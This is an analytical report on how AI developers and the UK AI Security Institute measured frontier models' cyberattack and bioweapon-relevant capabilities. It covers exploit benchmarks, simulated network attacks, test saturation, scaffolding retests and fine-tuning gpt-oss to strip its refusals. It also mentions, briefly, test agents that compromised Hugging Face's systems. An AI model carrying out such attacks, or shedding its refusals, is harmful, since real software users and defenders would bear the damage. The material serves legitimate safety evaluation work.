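In March 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 was "far better at identifying and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them". On 7 April it announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from general release. About 50 industry partners got access through Project Glasswing, according to Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy*.

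Carlini, Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that the model could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's makers) in every major operating system and web browser when a user directed it to. In an experiment with Firefox flaws that Opus 4.6 had found, Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits.

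The researchers also observed some uplift for people without specialist skills. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to find a serious flaw overnight and had a complete, working exploit by morning. This is an anecdote, and software engineers at an AI company are far from typical novices, but the evidence is a working exploit rather than answers to written questions.

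Access was restricted so that defenders could start fixing important systems before similar models became widely available. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) added that Anthropic had worried most about the model's ability to turn single flaws into complete attacks, and less about its ability to find flaws.

Anthropic placed tighter limits on this model than OpenAI placed on the models it rated High, although no rule about cyberattacks required Anthropic to do so. Anthropic's description in April also comes close to OpenAI's definition of Critical, a label OpenAI did not apply to any model until September. Dating the change by the formal levels alone would therefore place it about five months too late.

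### The UK AI Security Institute's findings

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, compares models from different companies. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview had a 73% success rate on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish The Last Ones, a 32-step simulated attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model.

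Anthropic had expected other companies to need six to 18 months to release a model with cyber abilities similar to Mythos Preview's. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the same simulation as Mythos Preview about three weeks later, in two of ten attempts. GPT-5.5 also did better than Mythos Preview on a range of capture-the-flag tasks.

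OpenAI treated GPT-5.5 as High and made it available in ChatGPT. OpenAI and Anthropic handled their models very differently despite similar results on these tests, perhaps partly because AISI's simulation does not measure the exploit development that most worried Anthropic.

The results continued to improve. AISI found that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and was the first model to finish the institute's other simulation, Cooling Tower. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol finished The Last Ones in seven of ten attempts.

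Each model had only ten attempts, so small differences in successes mean little. GPT-5.5, for example, succeeded twice in one round and three times in a later one. GPT-5.6 Sol's seven successes against GPT-5.5's two only suggest that it is more capable, because equally able models would produce a gap that large about 7% of the time, according to Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small counts.

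AISI qualified these successes, noting that the models started with network access and instructions to attack, the simulated networks had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. It concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. AISI also capped how much text each model could process per attempt. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the cap, so the results probably underestimate its capability.

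### How OpenAI ruled out Critical for GPT-5.6

Under OpenAI's definition, a model is Critical if it can exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems, which are systems whose makers have added protections against attack. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

OpenAI tested whether GPT-5.6 could exploit unknown flaws by having Sol work for days on widely used, hardened software, including browsers. Sol found credible flaws and sometimes gained partial control of a program, but it never produced a complete working exploit. It was weakest at judging which flaws deserved serious effort. OpenAI took the result as important evidence that Sol had High cyber capability, and as evidence that it did not reach Critical. OpenAI did not test Terra and Luna separately for Critical capability, reasoning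 that weaker models would not succeed where Sol had failed.

OpenAI's wording on High was also firmer by then. It still wrote of "treating" the three models as High, the word it had used in February, but added that Terra and Luna "do reach" the threshold. Irregular had found that Sol could discover zero-day vulnerabilities in widely used systems, including a database and a mobile operating system. Automating the discovery and exploitation of relevant flaws is one of the two ways to qualify as High, so OpenAI no longer had to rely only on the argument that it could not rule High out.

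### From precaution to finding with GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra met its Critical threshold for cyber capability. It tightened security and paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements. On 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra met the threshold.

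OpenAI used the same written definition of Critical in both announcements. It had continued some work on Astra in between, so the model may have changed a little, but the company attributed the new verdict to further evidence and testing. It began the August safeguards as a precaution, but by September it was saying that the model had the ability.

OpenAI's most direct evidence came from tests supervised by its own security experts. They gave Astra a goal, the target's source code and some common research tools, and let it run up to 64 copies of itself as assistants. The experts could step in for safety and check the results, but could not offer ideas or steer the research. According to Astra's system card, the model found several unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into a working attack after 29 hours. The experts then discovered that this copy of the browser lacked some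 of the public version's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. In a separate test on a hardened operating system, the model took less than 12 hours to turn an ordinary user's access into full control.

Astra's 100% score on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can exploit known flaws in a browser component, is weaker evidence because OpenAI suspected that the model had memorized some of the flaws from its training data. On one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw and used a different known flaw that it recalled. OpenAI therefore built a newer version from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws. Astra did much better on this version than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two zero-day vulnerabilities. In another internal test, on software resembling parts of OpenAI's own systems, Astra broke 10 of 22 targets and Sol broke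 one. All but one of the flaws in that test were zero-days.

Irregular also found a large improvement. Astra solved nine of ten long scenarios at least once, seven months after GPT-5.3-Codex had solved none. On FrontierCyber, which uses real software and hardware, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, while Sol solved 34. (In July, Irregular had reported that Sol solved 19 of 197, so figures from the two rounds are not directly comparable.) But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

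That result fits poorly with OpenAI's verdict, since the definition of Critical requires success against many hardened systems. The two sets of tests may have differed in how much time and computing power the model had, or in what the testers counted as hardened. OpenAI's own demonstrations show that Astra could break at least one hardened browser and one hardened operating system without human guidance. The conclusion that it could break "many" such systems is a judgment, which its successes on other real software support but do not prove. Even so, OpenAI had much stronger grounds for this verdict than for the one in February, because it had seen the model do what the definition describes.

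Models without a Critical rating could also do real damage. Earlier in the summer, AI agents running one of OpenAI's cyber tests had compromised the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, and OpenAI had not yet rated any model Critical.

### Checking verdicts against real software

In the same system card and under the same framework, OpenAI gave Astra a finding in cybersecurity and a precautionary designation in biology. This difference comes mostly from what testers can check in each domain, and greater caution about one domain cannot explain it.

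Testers can check directly whether an exploit works by running it on an isolated copy of the software, where it harms nobody, and seeing whether it gives the attacker control. The software's makers can then confirm the flaw and repair it. A model cannot have memorised a flaw that was previously unknown. Anthropic turned to zero-day vulnerabilities partly for this reason, and partly because Mythos Preview had mostly saturated its existing benchmarks.

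Carlini and colleagues reported that all 112 flaws that Opus 4.6 found and Anthropic sent to Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, were real. They also reported that outside security experts reviewed 198 reports from Mythos Preview and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases.

In biology, the equivalent test would be to let a novice try to make a weapon with a model's help, which no responsible researcher would do. Testers have to use harmless stand-ins, so they can't directly measure how much the model would help a novice make a real weapon.

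The advantage in cybersecurity applies mainly to successes, because a failed attempt may only mean that the model needed more time or better tools. OpenAI's July conclusion that GPT-5.6 was below Critical is therefore less certain than its September conclusion that Astra was above it. In biology, by contrast, OpenAI has had better grounds for ruling out Critical than for confirming High.

A working exploit is also only part of an attack. To do severe damage, attackers may have to move through a defended organisation, stay hidden and continue the attack for weeks. Testers can't try that on a real hospital or power company. AISI plans to add active monitoring and real-time responses to its simulations, which would make them more like these targets.

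Outsiders cannot check most of the evidence at the time of the announcement, because publishing an unrepaired flaw would help attackers. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, more than 99% of the flaws it had found were still unrepaired. For some of them, the company published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a document without revealing its contents. Once the software's makers have repaired a flaw and Anthropic releases the document, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that the company had the evidence in April.

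## What test scores show across successive models

Between 2023 and 2026, newer models scored far higher than older ones on biology and hacking tests. If this improvement explains why developers raised their risk assessments, scores on unchanged tests should have risen at about the same time as the assessments. They largely did in cybersecurity. In biology, models overtook human experts on several tests about a year before any developer raised its assessment, and o3 and GPT-5 scored almost the same even though OpenAI assessed their risk differently.

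### Biology scores and expert baselines

Several developers have used SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, so its results form a good public series for biology. Its questions, which include images, test whether a model can troubleshoot laboratory procedures. In the version SecureBio recommends, the model must identify every correct option in a list. Human experts scored about 22% on questions chosen to suit their specialities.

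The table gives scores on this version. The o1 score and the first o3 score come from Reed, McCaslin and Righetti's comparison of developers' reports, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025). The later o3 score and the GPT-5 score come from OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), and the last two scores come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview.

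| Model | Release | Score | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | December 2024 | 35% | SecureBio |
| o3 | April 2025 | 44%, then 42.0% in a later round | SecureBio |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 41.4% | SecureBio |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 48.3% | Anthropic |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 57.4% | Anthropic |

OpenAI rated o1 only Medium for biology, although o1 scored well above the experts. Passing the expert baseline on this test therefore cannot explain why OpenAI's assessment changed in 2025. GPT-5, which OpenAI treated as High, averaged 0.6 points lower than o3, which OpenAI kept below High. GPT-5's results varied by more than that from one run to the next.

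The 2026 scores are higher, but part of the gap between GPT-5 and the Claude models may come from differences in how they were tested. SecureBio averaged ten runs, while Anthropic gave its models search tools and published the best score from several versions of each model. The increase from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview is more reliable because Anthropic ran the test the same way both times. In September, GPT-6 Astra set records on two versions of SecureBio's test.

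The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers a longer period, from 2022 to October 2025. AISI wrote more than 280 open-ended questions on biology and gave them to people with PhDs or equivalent experience, who scored 38%. The best models of 2022 scored about 40% lower than these experts, or roughly 23%. Models overtook the experts at the start of 2024, and by 2025 they scored up to 60% higher, or roughly 61%.

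Models took longer to overtake experts at more practical kinds of help. They first gave better troubleshooting advice than experts in mid-2024, and first wrote workable laboratory procedures late that year. In mid-2025 they first beat experts on questions that combine text with images, such as a photograph of bacterial colonies in a dish. AISI based these questions on problems a novice would face when following a procedure, so they are directly relevant to thresholds about novices. The timing also roughly matches the developers' revisions, since Anthropic applied ASL-3 in May 2025 and OpenAI first treated a model as High in July. But AISI plots the best score achieved so far and does not compare individual models, so its trend cannot show what changed from one release to the next.

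Scores on Anthropic's other biology tests improved less evenly. On two long virology tasks, Mythos Preview scored 0.81 and 0.94, against 0.79 and 0.91 for Opus 4.6. Anthropic considers anything above 0.80 notable, so a gain of 0.02 on the first task moved the model past that threshold. Mythos Preview did worse than Opus 4.6 on a test of evading the screening of DNA orders. However, it was the first model to come close to leading experts at predicting how RNA sequences would function and designing better ones. Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company, had given the same task to 57 specialists since 2018. The model's average score was in their top quarter, but below the best of them.

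### Cyberattack scores

AISI grades its hacking tasks by the experience a person would need to solve them. In late 2023, the best models succeeded less than 9% of the time on apprentice-level tasks, which suit someone with one to three years' experience. By late 2025 they succeeded half the time, and one model had solved tasks meant for people with more than ten years' experience. According to The Decoder, every leading model had fully solved the basic tasks by February 2026, when OpenAI first treated a model as High for cybersecurity.

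Scores on the expert-level tasks still differed between models that spring. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 succeeded on 71.4% of them and its predecessor, GPT-5.4, on 52.4%. OpenAI treated both models as High, so its formal level did not reflect the gain of 19 percentage points.

AISI also converts its results into a time horizon, the length of task a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task would take a human expert. It estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The revision raised the implied yearly growth from nearly threefold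 to nearly sixfold. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend.

Part of that revision may come from the choice of period. The trend AISI published in 2025 went back to early 2023, while the faster estimate starts in late 2024, when models that reason at length first appeared. The faster estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever single model is left out. It is close to the 4.2 months that AISI calculated from the results of METR, a nonprofit that measures time horizons in software engineering.

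These tasks test skills one at a time. To see whether models can combine them, AISI uses The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated attack that Folkerts and colleagues described in a 2026 paper. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains that the model has to steal data from a protected internal database and that the steps are grouped into nine milestones. The attack includes stealing passwords, moving between machines and figuring out how unfamiliar software works. The network has about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete the attack.

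Mythos Preview completed the attack in three in ten attempts in April, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in seven in ten in July. A modest gain in skill could produce such a jump. Anterola and colleagues calculate the chance of completing an attack by multiplying the chances of completing each phase. If the nine milestones were equally hard, a model with an 87% chance at each would finish about three attempts in ten, and a model with a 96% chance would finish about seven. OpenAI's cyber thresholds refer to whole operations without human help, so a model can cross them suddenly even if its skills improve steadily.

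AISI has since built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no attack route planted by its designers. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Thesis9 adds that nobody was defending the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start.

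The head start makes GPT-6.2 Astra's record on this range less impressive, but other evidence also points to a large improvement. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-6 Astra solved more than twice as many real-system challenges as Sol. OpenAI ruled out Critical for Sol in July and found in September that Astra met the same definition, and a better model is a good explanation for that change.

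Improvements in the models explain the first High designation in cybersecurity less well. In August 2025, Pattern Labs (now Irregular) found that GPT-5 succeeded on 49% of network attack tasks, 35% of tasks on finding and exploiting flaws, and 51% of tasks on evading detection. Six months later, GPT-5.3-Codex did far better on the first two kinds of task, although Irregular may have changed the tasks in between. But GPT-5.2, which OpenAI kept below High, had already scored even higher on both, so the improvements explain why OpenAI was approaching a High designation that winter but not why it made one in February.

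Models from other companies have improved too. The AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* examined models that anyone can download. The best, GLM-5.2, was released in June 2026 and performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

### ChatGPT agent and o3 compared

OpenAI gave many of the same tests to o3, which it kept below High for biology, and to ChatGPT agent, the first model it treated as High.

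| Test | ChatGPT agent compared with o3 | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, 350 questions | No better | Average 40%; all models above it |
| Open-ended protocol questions, 108 | Better; highest of any model | Median 42%; all models below it |
| Tacit knowledge, multiple choice | o3 still led in August | 80th percentile 63%; all models above it |
| Hard virology questions, 15 | Both failed | At least one expert had answered each |
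| Hard literature questions, 10 | 4 correct, against an average of 1.5 | No score given |
| Capture-the-flag challenges, over 100 | About the same | No score given |
| Cyber range, two scenarios | Neither model solved either without help | No score given |

The virology result gave OpenAI no reason to treat the two models differently. The human average was also too low to be an informative threshold, since even GPT-4o, which OpenAI had rated Low for biological threats, scored above it.

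The agent did lead on the protocol questions, but it scored below 42%, the median of the 19 PhD scientists OpenAI used as a baseline. Each question describes a common laboratory procedure with a serious error in it, reports the failed result, and asks how to fix the procedure. If we treat the 108 questions as a sample of all those OpenAI might have asked, a score near 42% has a margin of error of about nine points either way. OpenAI's published margins reflect only how much a model's answers vary between attempts, and the company acknowledges that they can be too narrow.

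The clearest gain was on the literature questions. SecureBio chose ten that required finding information in one or more publications and that o3 usually got wrong. A model with o3's average success rate would get four or more right only about 5% of the time. An equally able model with different strengths would probably do better than o3 on these questions, because they were chosen for o3's failures. But SecureBio chose the 15 hard virology questions for the same reason, and the agent failed those, so the selection probably does not explain the whole gain.

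SecureBio also tested the agent on questions about human pathogens and molecular biology, where it did worse than o3. The product appeared to change during this testing, and the agent began answering after about 15 seconds of reasoning instead of searching at length as it had before. These scores are therefore poor evidence of what the agent could do at its best.

The tests show that the agent was better at finding and combining published information, with little sign of a gain in the practical knowledge a novice lacks. OpenAI argued that several small improvements could together move a model over the threshold. The scores partly support this, since o3 scored nine points higher than o1 on the recommended version of the virology test. But o3 already had that ability when OpenAI placed it below High. The further improvement from o3 to the agent was real but narrow, and too small to explain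 the new rating by itself.

### How changed tests break comparisons

OpenAI may not have known in April how much o3 had improved on o1. It had used an easier version of the virology test, in which the model picks a single correct answer, and both models scored 59%. On SecureBio's recommended version, which was published later, o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%. Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier version may have been saturated, which would have hidden the difference. They also note that its questions were slightly different.

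If OpenAI saw the new results before July, it had reason to think its models were closer to the threshold than its own test had indicated. In that case, better measurement contributed to the decision, along with any improvement in the model. The better format does not explain why OpenAI also treated GPT-5 as High, because GPT-5 and o3 still tied on the harder version of the test.

The new format also lowered the expert baseline from 40% to 22.1%. GPT-5 scored 41.4% on the new format, nearly twice the experts' score. Comparing that result with the old baseline would make the model look only about as good as a human expert.

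OpenAI also changed its set of capture-the-flag challenges between o3 and ChatGPT agent. It added more recent challenges and removed trivial ones, which lowered models' scores by roughly 30 to 50%. Comparing the agent's score with o3's published score would have made the agent look much weaker, so OpenAI also ran o3 and another earlier model, o4-mini, on the new set. It found little difference between the three. It did not let the models browse the web, because solutions to public challenges are often online.

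Browsing causes the same problem in biology, because a model that finds the answer key online can score well without being able to work out the answers itself. OpenAI had reported that o3 with browsing scored 43% on the protocol questions, just above the expert median of 42%. After OpenAI did more to keep such contaminated answers out of the results, o3's score fell below the median, although the model was no less capable. For GPT-5, the measures included blocking certain websites and having staff review any run that an automated check flagged for cheating.

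Developers sometimes change several parts of a test at once. For GPT-5, OpenAI expanded its cyber range from two scenarios to five and increased the number of attempts at the easier ones from 16 to 30. ChatGPT agent, which had failed all 16 attempts at the simpler of the two original scenarios, solved it once in 30. A model with a 1-in-30 chance of success on each attempt would fail 16 times in a row more often than not, so the new result is no sign that the agent had improved.

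When the test changes between models, the difference in their published scores reflects changes in both the model and the test. Rerunning old models on the new test solves much of this problem, but only while the developer still has the old model and is willing to pay for the work.

### Why saturation pushes verdicts upward

A test can also lose its value even if it stays the same. Once nearly every model passes, the developer can no longer cite a failure as evidence that its newest model is safe.

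Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model is over a threshold. Its test would be passed by 95% of models over the threshold and 20% of models under it. If the new model fails, the chance that it is over the threshold drops below 1%. Now suppose that, because of general progress, 95% of models under the threshold would also pass. If the new model passes, the chance stays at 10%. The result is no evidence that the model is over the threshold, but a developer that clears models only when the chance is below 5% can no longer clear this one.

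When a policy requires developers to show that a model is safe, saturated tests therefore lead to higher risk assessments. Models have to improve to saturate a test, but the improvement may be in skills that fall well short of the risk threshold. Even then, the developer can no longer use the test as evidence of safety.

Anthropic described this happening with a set of AI research tasks. It had used them to rule out that its models could greatly accelerate AI development, reasoning that a model that failed them probably lacked the necessary skills. Mythos Preview exceeded the top human performance thresholds on all of them, as had the models immediately before it. Anthropic concluded that the tasks no longer gave evidence that a model was below the threshold for greatly accelerating AI development. It still judged Mythos Preview to be below that threshold, but with less confidence than for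 any earlier model.

Anthropic has also changed which biology tests it uses. Its report on Claude Opus 4 included four parts of LAB-Bench, a set of questions about biological research. For Mythos Preview, the company left out the chemical and biological tests that Claude Opus 4.5 had already saturated, and it no longer used LAB-Bench to assess weapons risk. The system card still included the LAB-Bench part on interpreting scientific figures, but only as a measure of general ability.

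With fewer informative scores, Anthropic relied more on judgment. It looked for acceleration in the overall trend and collected staff members' impressions of the model, methods that it said involved "more fundamental uncertainty". Anthropic wrote that it was "hard to be confident" whether a model passed the threshold for help with known biological and chemical weapons, but it applied strong safeguards anyway.

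AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens (small units of text) per task in its time-horizon series, because without the limit they succeed too often for it to calculate a horizon. Even with the limit, Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time. The limit makes scores comparable over time, but those scores understate what the models can do.

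Harder tests can provide evidence that saturated tests no longer do. Zero Energy clearly separated Sol from Astra when models were already finishing The Last Ones in most attempts. OpenAI's newer tests of biological design still let it rule out Critical capability, but some of its biology tests for High capability may already be saturated.

### Written answers and laboratory work

Many biologists would object that written tests are weak evidence of whether a model can help someone make a weapon. The experts who score 22% on the virology test can work with viruses, so the test must leave out much of what makes them capable. Anthropic acknowledges that even a perfect written procedure would leave a large gap between plan and execution, because the virus work covered by its tests is difficult even for experts.

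In Anthropic's own results, Mythos Preview scored more than twice the expert average on the virology test. But the more than a dozen specialists who explored how it might help someone cause a biological or chemical catastrophe gave it a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, meaning it could save an expert meaningful time. Only two biology specialists rated it 3, meaning it was comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and none rated it 4.

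The specialists found that the model often chose complicated approaches over simple ones and stated speculation as confidently as established fact. It also tended to build on a user's mistaken assumptions without questioning them. A multiple-choice test is unlikely to reveal these faults, because the question writer has already decided which possibilities are worth considering.

AISI has partly answered the objection. It scores models' laboratory procedures on a ten-point scale, where a score below five means the procedure lacks an essential component, and it has confirmed in a real laboratory that selected procedures are feasible. This is better evidence than a quiz score, but it mainly tests the instructions rather than whether a novice could carry them out.

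The objection also applies less to low scores, because a model that fails basic troubleshooting questions is unlikely to be much help in the laboratory. It was therefore reasonable to be reassured by low scores in 2023, although today's high scores are a weak reason for alarm.

Test results are more direct evidence of potential harm in cybersecurity than in biology, though a gap remains. Anterola and colleagues consider The Last Ones the best public proxy for a model's ability to carry out long attacks, but caution that it does not directly measure success in real cybercrime. They used it to help work out how to express a cyber threshold in terms of expected harm. They tried the same approach in biology but found the evidence too limited to support any number.

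## How much earlier testing left undiscovered

Developers may also have raised their risk assessments because their earlier tests missed some of what their models could do. The most direct way to check is to retest an old model with better methods.

Researchers have published several retests of this kind in cybersecurity, and some found very large gains. Most used easy tests, so they show that early testing was poor, but not that developers had cleared a dangerous model. There is much less evidence in biology.

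### Two hacking tests repeated with better tools

In 2024, Meta tested language models on CyberSecEval 2, whose tasks included finding and exploiting memory errors in small programs. The models did badly, and Meta concluded that they were unlikely to disrupt cyberattack and defence in their current state. Meta had given each model a program's full source code and asked for an input that would break the program, without letting the model write out its reasoning or run the program first.

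Glazunov and Brand (2024), two researchers at Google's security team Project Zero, thought this made the tasks unrealistically hard. They repeated the tasks with a scaffold called Naptime, which let the model browse the code, run Python, use a debugger and take up to 16 steps. One group of tasks involved buffer overflows, in which a program writes more data into a block of memory than it can hold. GPT-4 Turbo had scored 0.05 out of 1 on these tasks in Meta's paper. With Naptime, it scored 0.71 with one attempt and 1.00 with ten.

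Most of this gain came from giving the model tools and room to reason. When Glazunov and Brand reran Meta's prompt without the scaffold, GPT-4 Turbo reached only 0.20 even with 20 attempts. Naptime did much less for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which rose from 0.02 to 0.04 in one attempt. The researchers thought smaller models struggled to combine so many steps reliably. Sometimes, though, a small change to the prompt helped a lot. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.26 in 20 attempts, and up to 0.72 after the researchers added a sentence telling it to find a vulnerability and exploit it.

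The second group of tasks, in which the model had to crash a program by corrupting its memory, showed a smaller improvement. The headline result was a rise from 0.24 to 0.76, but the 0.24 was a different model's score. GPT-4 Turbo had scored 0.16, and a better crash detector alone doubled that. Some of the programs also had an unintended weakness that made them easy to crash. With the weakness removed and the detector in place, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.26 in one attempt without Naptime and 0.32 with it. In 20 attempts, it scored 0.32 without Naptime and 0.55 with it.

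Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, retested models on InterCode-CTF, which consists of capture-the-flag challenges written for high-school students. Their best agent solved 95% of 85 tasks, while earlier studies had reported 29% and 40%. That comparison overstates the effect of better methods, because the earlier studies used Gemini 1.0 and GPT-4, while the new agent combined GPT-4o with o1-preview. With roughly the original setup, GPT-4o alone solved 30% of the tasks in one attempt and 50% in ten attempts. It solved 92% in five attempts with the new scaffold.

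The new scaffold had the model plan and write down a thought before each action. It also gave the model more turns and the software that hackers normally use. No single part was essential. Cutting the limit from 30 turns to ten reduced the success rate from 95% to 90%, and leaving out the extra software reduced it to 91%. The scaffold change that reduced it most, to 85%, was removing a feature that made the model write its commands in the correct format. Some of the original failures may therefore have come from formatting errors rather than a lack of hacking ability.

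Some of the successes may not have reflected much hacking skill either. When the researchers told an agent to submit answers without solving the tasks, it got nine right. Seven of those took only one or two turns, which suggested that the tasks were simple, but Turtayev and colleagues could not rule out that some answers had been in the training data.

Both retests show that testers in 2023 and 2024 seriously underestimated what models could do on these tasks, but not that any verdict should have been High. InterCode-CTF is a test for teenagers, and Glazunov and Brand thought models still needed substantial progress before they could meaningfully affect the daily work of security researchers. Turtayev and colleagues listed OpenAI's system card for GPT-4o among the work their results contradicted, so OpenAI's Low cybersecurity rating for the model may have been too low. But OpenAI's High level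 concerns large-scale attacks on reasonably hardened targets, and neither retest demonstrated anything close to that.

### Removing refusals and training models further

The most thorough published attempt to find a model's hidden biological and cyber abilities tested gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in August 2025 for anyone to download and modify. Before the release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, trained copies of it to be as dangerous as they could make them. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars.

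The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with dangerous requests until it almost never refused. They then trained one copy on biology with a web browser and another on hacking challenges in a terminal. For biology, they used existing question sets, material collected with experts, and laboratory procedures in which they had planted errors for the model to find.

The biology scores rose substantially. The released model scored zero on long-form questions about creating a biological threat because it refused to answer, while the retrained copy beat the experts' score of about 20%. The retrained copy still scored below the experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, even though its training targeted that skill.

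The retrained copy's hacking scores barely changed. It did slightly better on professional-level challenges, but within the margin of error, and it solved none of the cyber range scenarios without hints. Removing refusals could not help, because the original model had never refused on these tests. Browsing didn't help much either, as the model didn't try it 74% of the time and found something useful only 4% of the time. It failed mostly for general reasons, such as managing time badly, mishandling tools and giving up on promising approaches.

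According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model did not reach High in either domain, even after this training. On average, the retrained copies also remained below o3, which OpenAI had placed below High. This is good evidence that a determined search in 2025 would not have found dangerous capabilities in every cleared model.

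It is weaker evidence about o3, because Wallace and colleagues did not retrain that model in the same way. OpenAI already considered o3 close to High in biology, so a modest gain might have changed its classification. Wallace and colleagues did compare gpt-oss with a helpful-only version of o3 in biology, so refusals, at least, did not lower o3's scores there. They also acknowledged that they had little training data, used simple scaffolds, and might have underestimated what gpt-oss could do.

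Other experiments found that further training made weaker models better at hacking. In *Cyber-Zero* (2025), it raised the success rate of Qwen3-14B, a small Chinese model, from 2.0% to 7.7% on challenges from a New York University competition. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) improved another Qwen model's performance on InterCode-CTF by more than 40% relative to its starting point, using only the equivalent of eight hours on one high-end processor and no outside help.

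Wei and colleagues identify five ways for an attacker to get more from the same model: more attempts, more turns in each attempt, better prompts, further training on the model's own successes, and a better workflow. By their comparison, OpenAI's report on o3 and Anthropic's on Claude 3.7 Sonnet covered only the first. Meta acknowledged a similar gap in its *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), where it said a fuller cyber assessment would include malicious fine-tuning and left that to future reports. In some of the tests Meta did run, the model described in general terms how to solve a challenge instead of using its tools to solve it.

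The table brings together the retests and the experiments with further training.

| Model | Test | First score | Later score | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | Buffer overflows | 0.05 | 0.71; 1.00 in ten attempts | Tools, reasoning and more steps |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Buffer overflows | 0.02 | 0.04; 0.12 in ten attempts | Tools, reasoning and more steps |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Buffer overflows | 0.01 | 0.40; 0.96 in ten attempts | Tools, reasoning and more steps |
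| GPT-4 Turbo | Memory corruption, corrected | 0.12 | 0.32; 0.51 in ten attempts | Tools, more steps and a crash detector |
| GPT-4 | InterCode-CTF | 47% | 62% | Ten attempts |
| GPT-4o | InterCode-CTF | 30% | 92% | New scaffold and five attempts |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Coder | InterCode-CTF | Baseline | Over 40% above baseline | Eight processor-hours of improvement |
| Qwen3-14B | University hacking challenges | 2.0% | 7.7% | Further training |
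| gpt-oss-120b | Professional hacking challenges | Below o3 | No clear gain | Further training and browsing |
| gpt-oss-120b | Long-form biology questions | 0% | Above experts' 20% | No refusals, further training, browsing |
| gpt-oss-120b | Errors in laboratory procedures | Below experts | Still below experts | Further training and browsing |

The first eight rows cover outside researchers' attempts to get better hacking performance from models that were already public. The biology rows compare two versions of a model that OpenAI was about to release.

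### Scaffolds and browsing

Developers usually build their scaffolds themselves, so a test result depends on what one team tried. In *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, Petrov and Volkov (2025) describe a hacking contest in March 2025 to which they invited outside teams to enter AI agents. It had 20 challenges and $7,500 in prizes. They had set the difficulty so that their own agent would solve about half the challenges, but it solved 14. Four of the seven agents in the contest each solved 19.

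One of those four teams spent about 500 hours developing its scaffold, and another spent 17. A large gain can therefore take little work, but the teams did not all use the same model, so the scaffold may not explain all of the difference. The organisers also made it easy for AI to enter the contest by choosing challenges that an agent could solve on its own machine.

A second contest showed that an unsuitable scaffold can make a test result badly misleading. The organisers entered an agent based on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The agent had solved 19 of 20 challenges in the first contest, but it solved five of 62 in the second. About two-thirds of the new challenges required interacting with other machines, which its scaffold did not support. The best agent solved 20.

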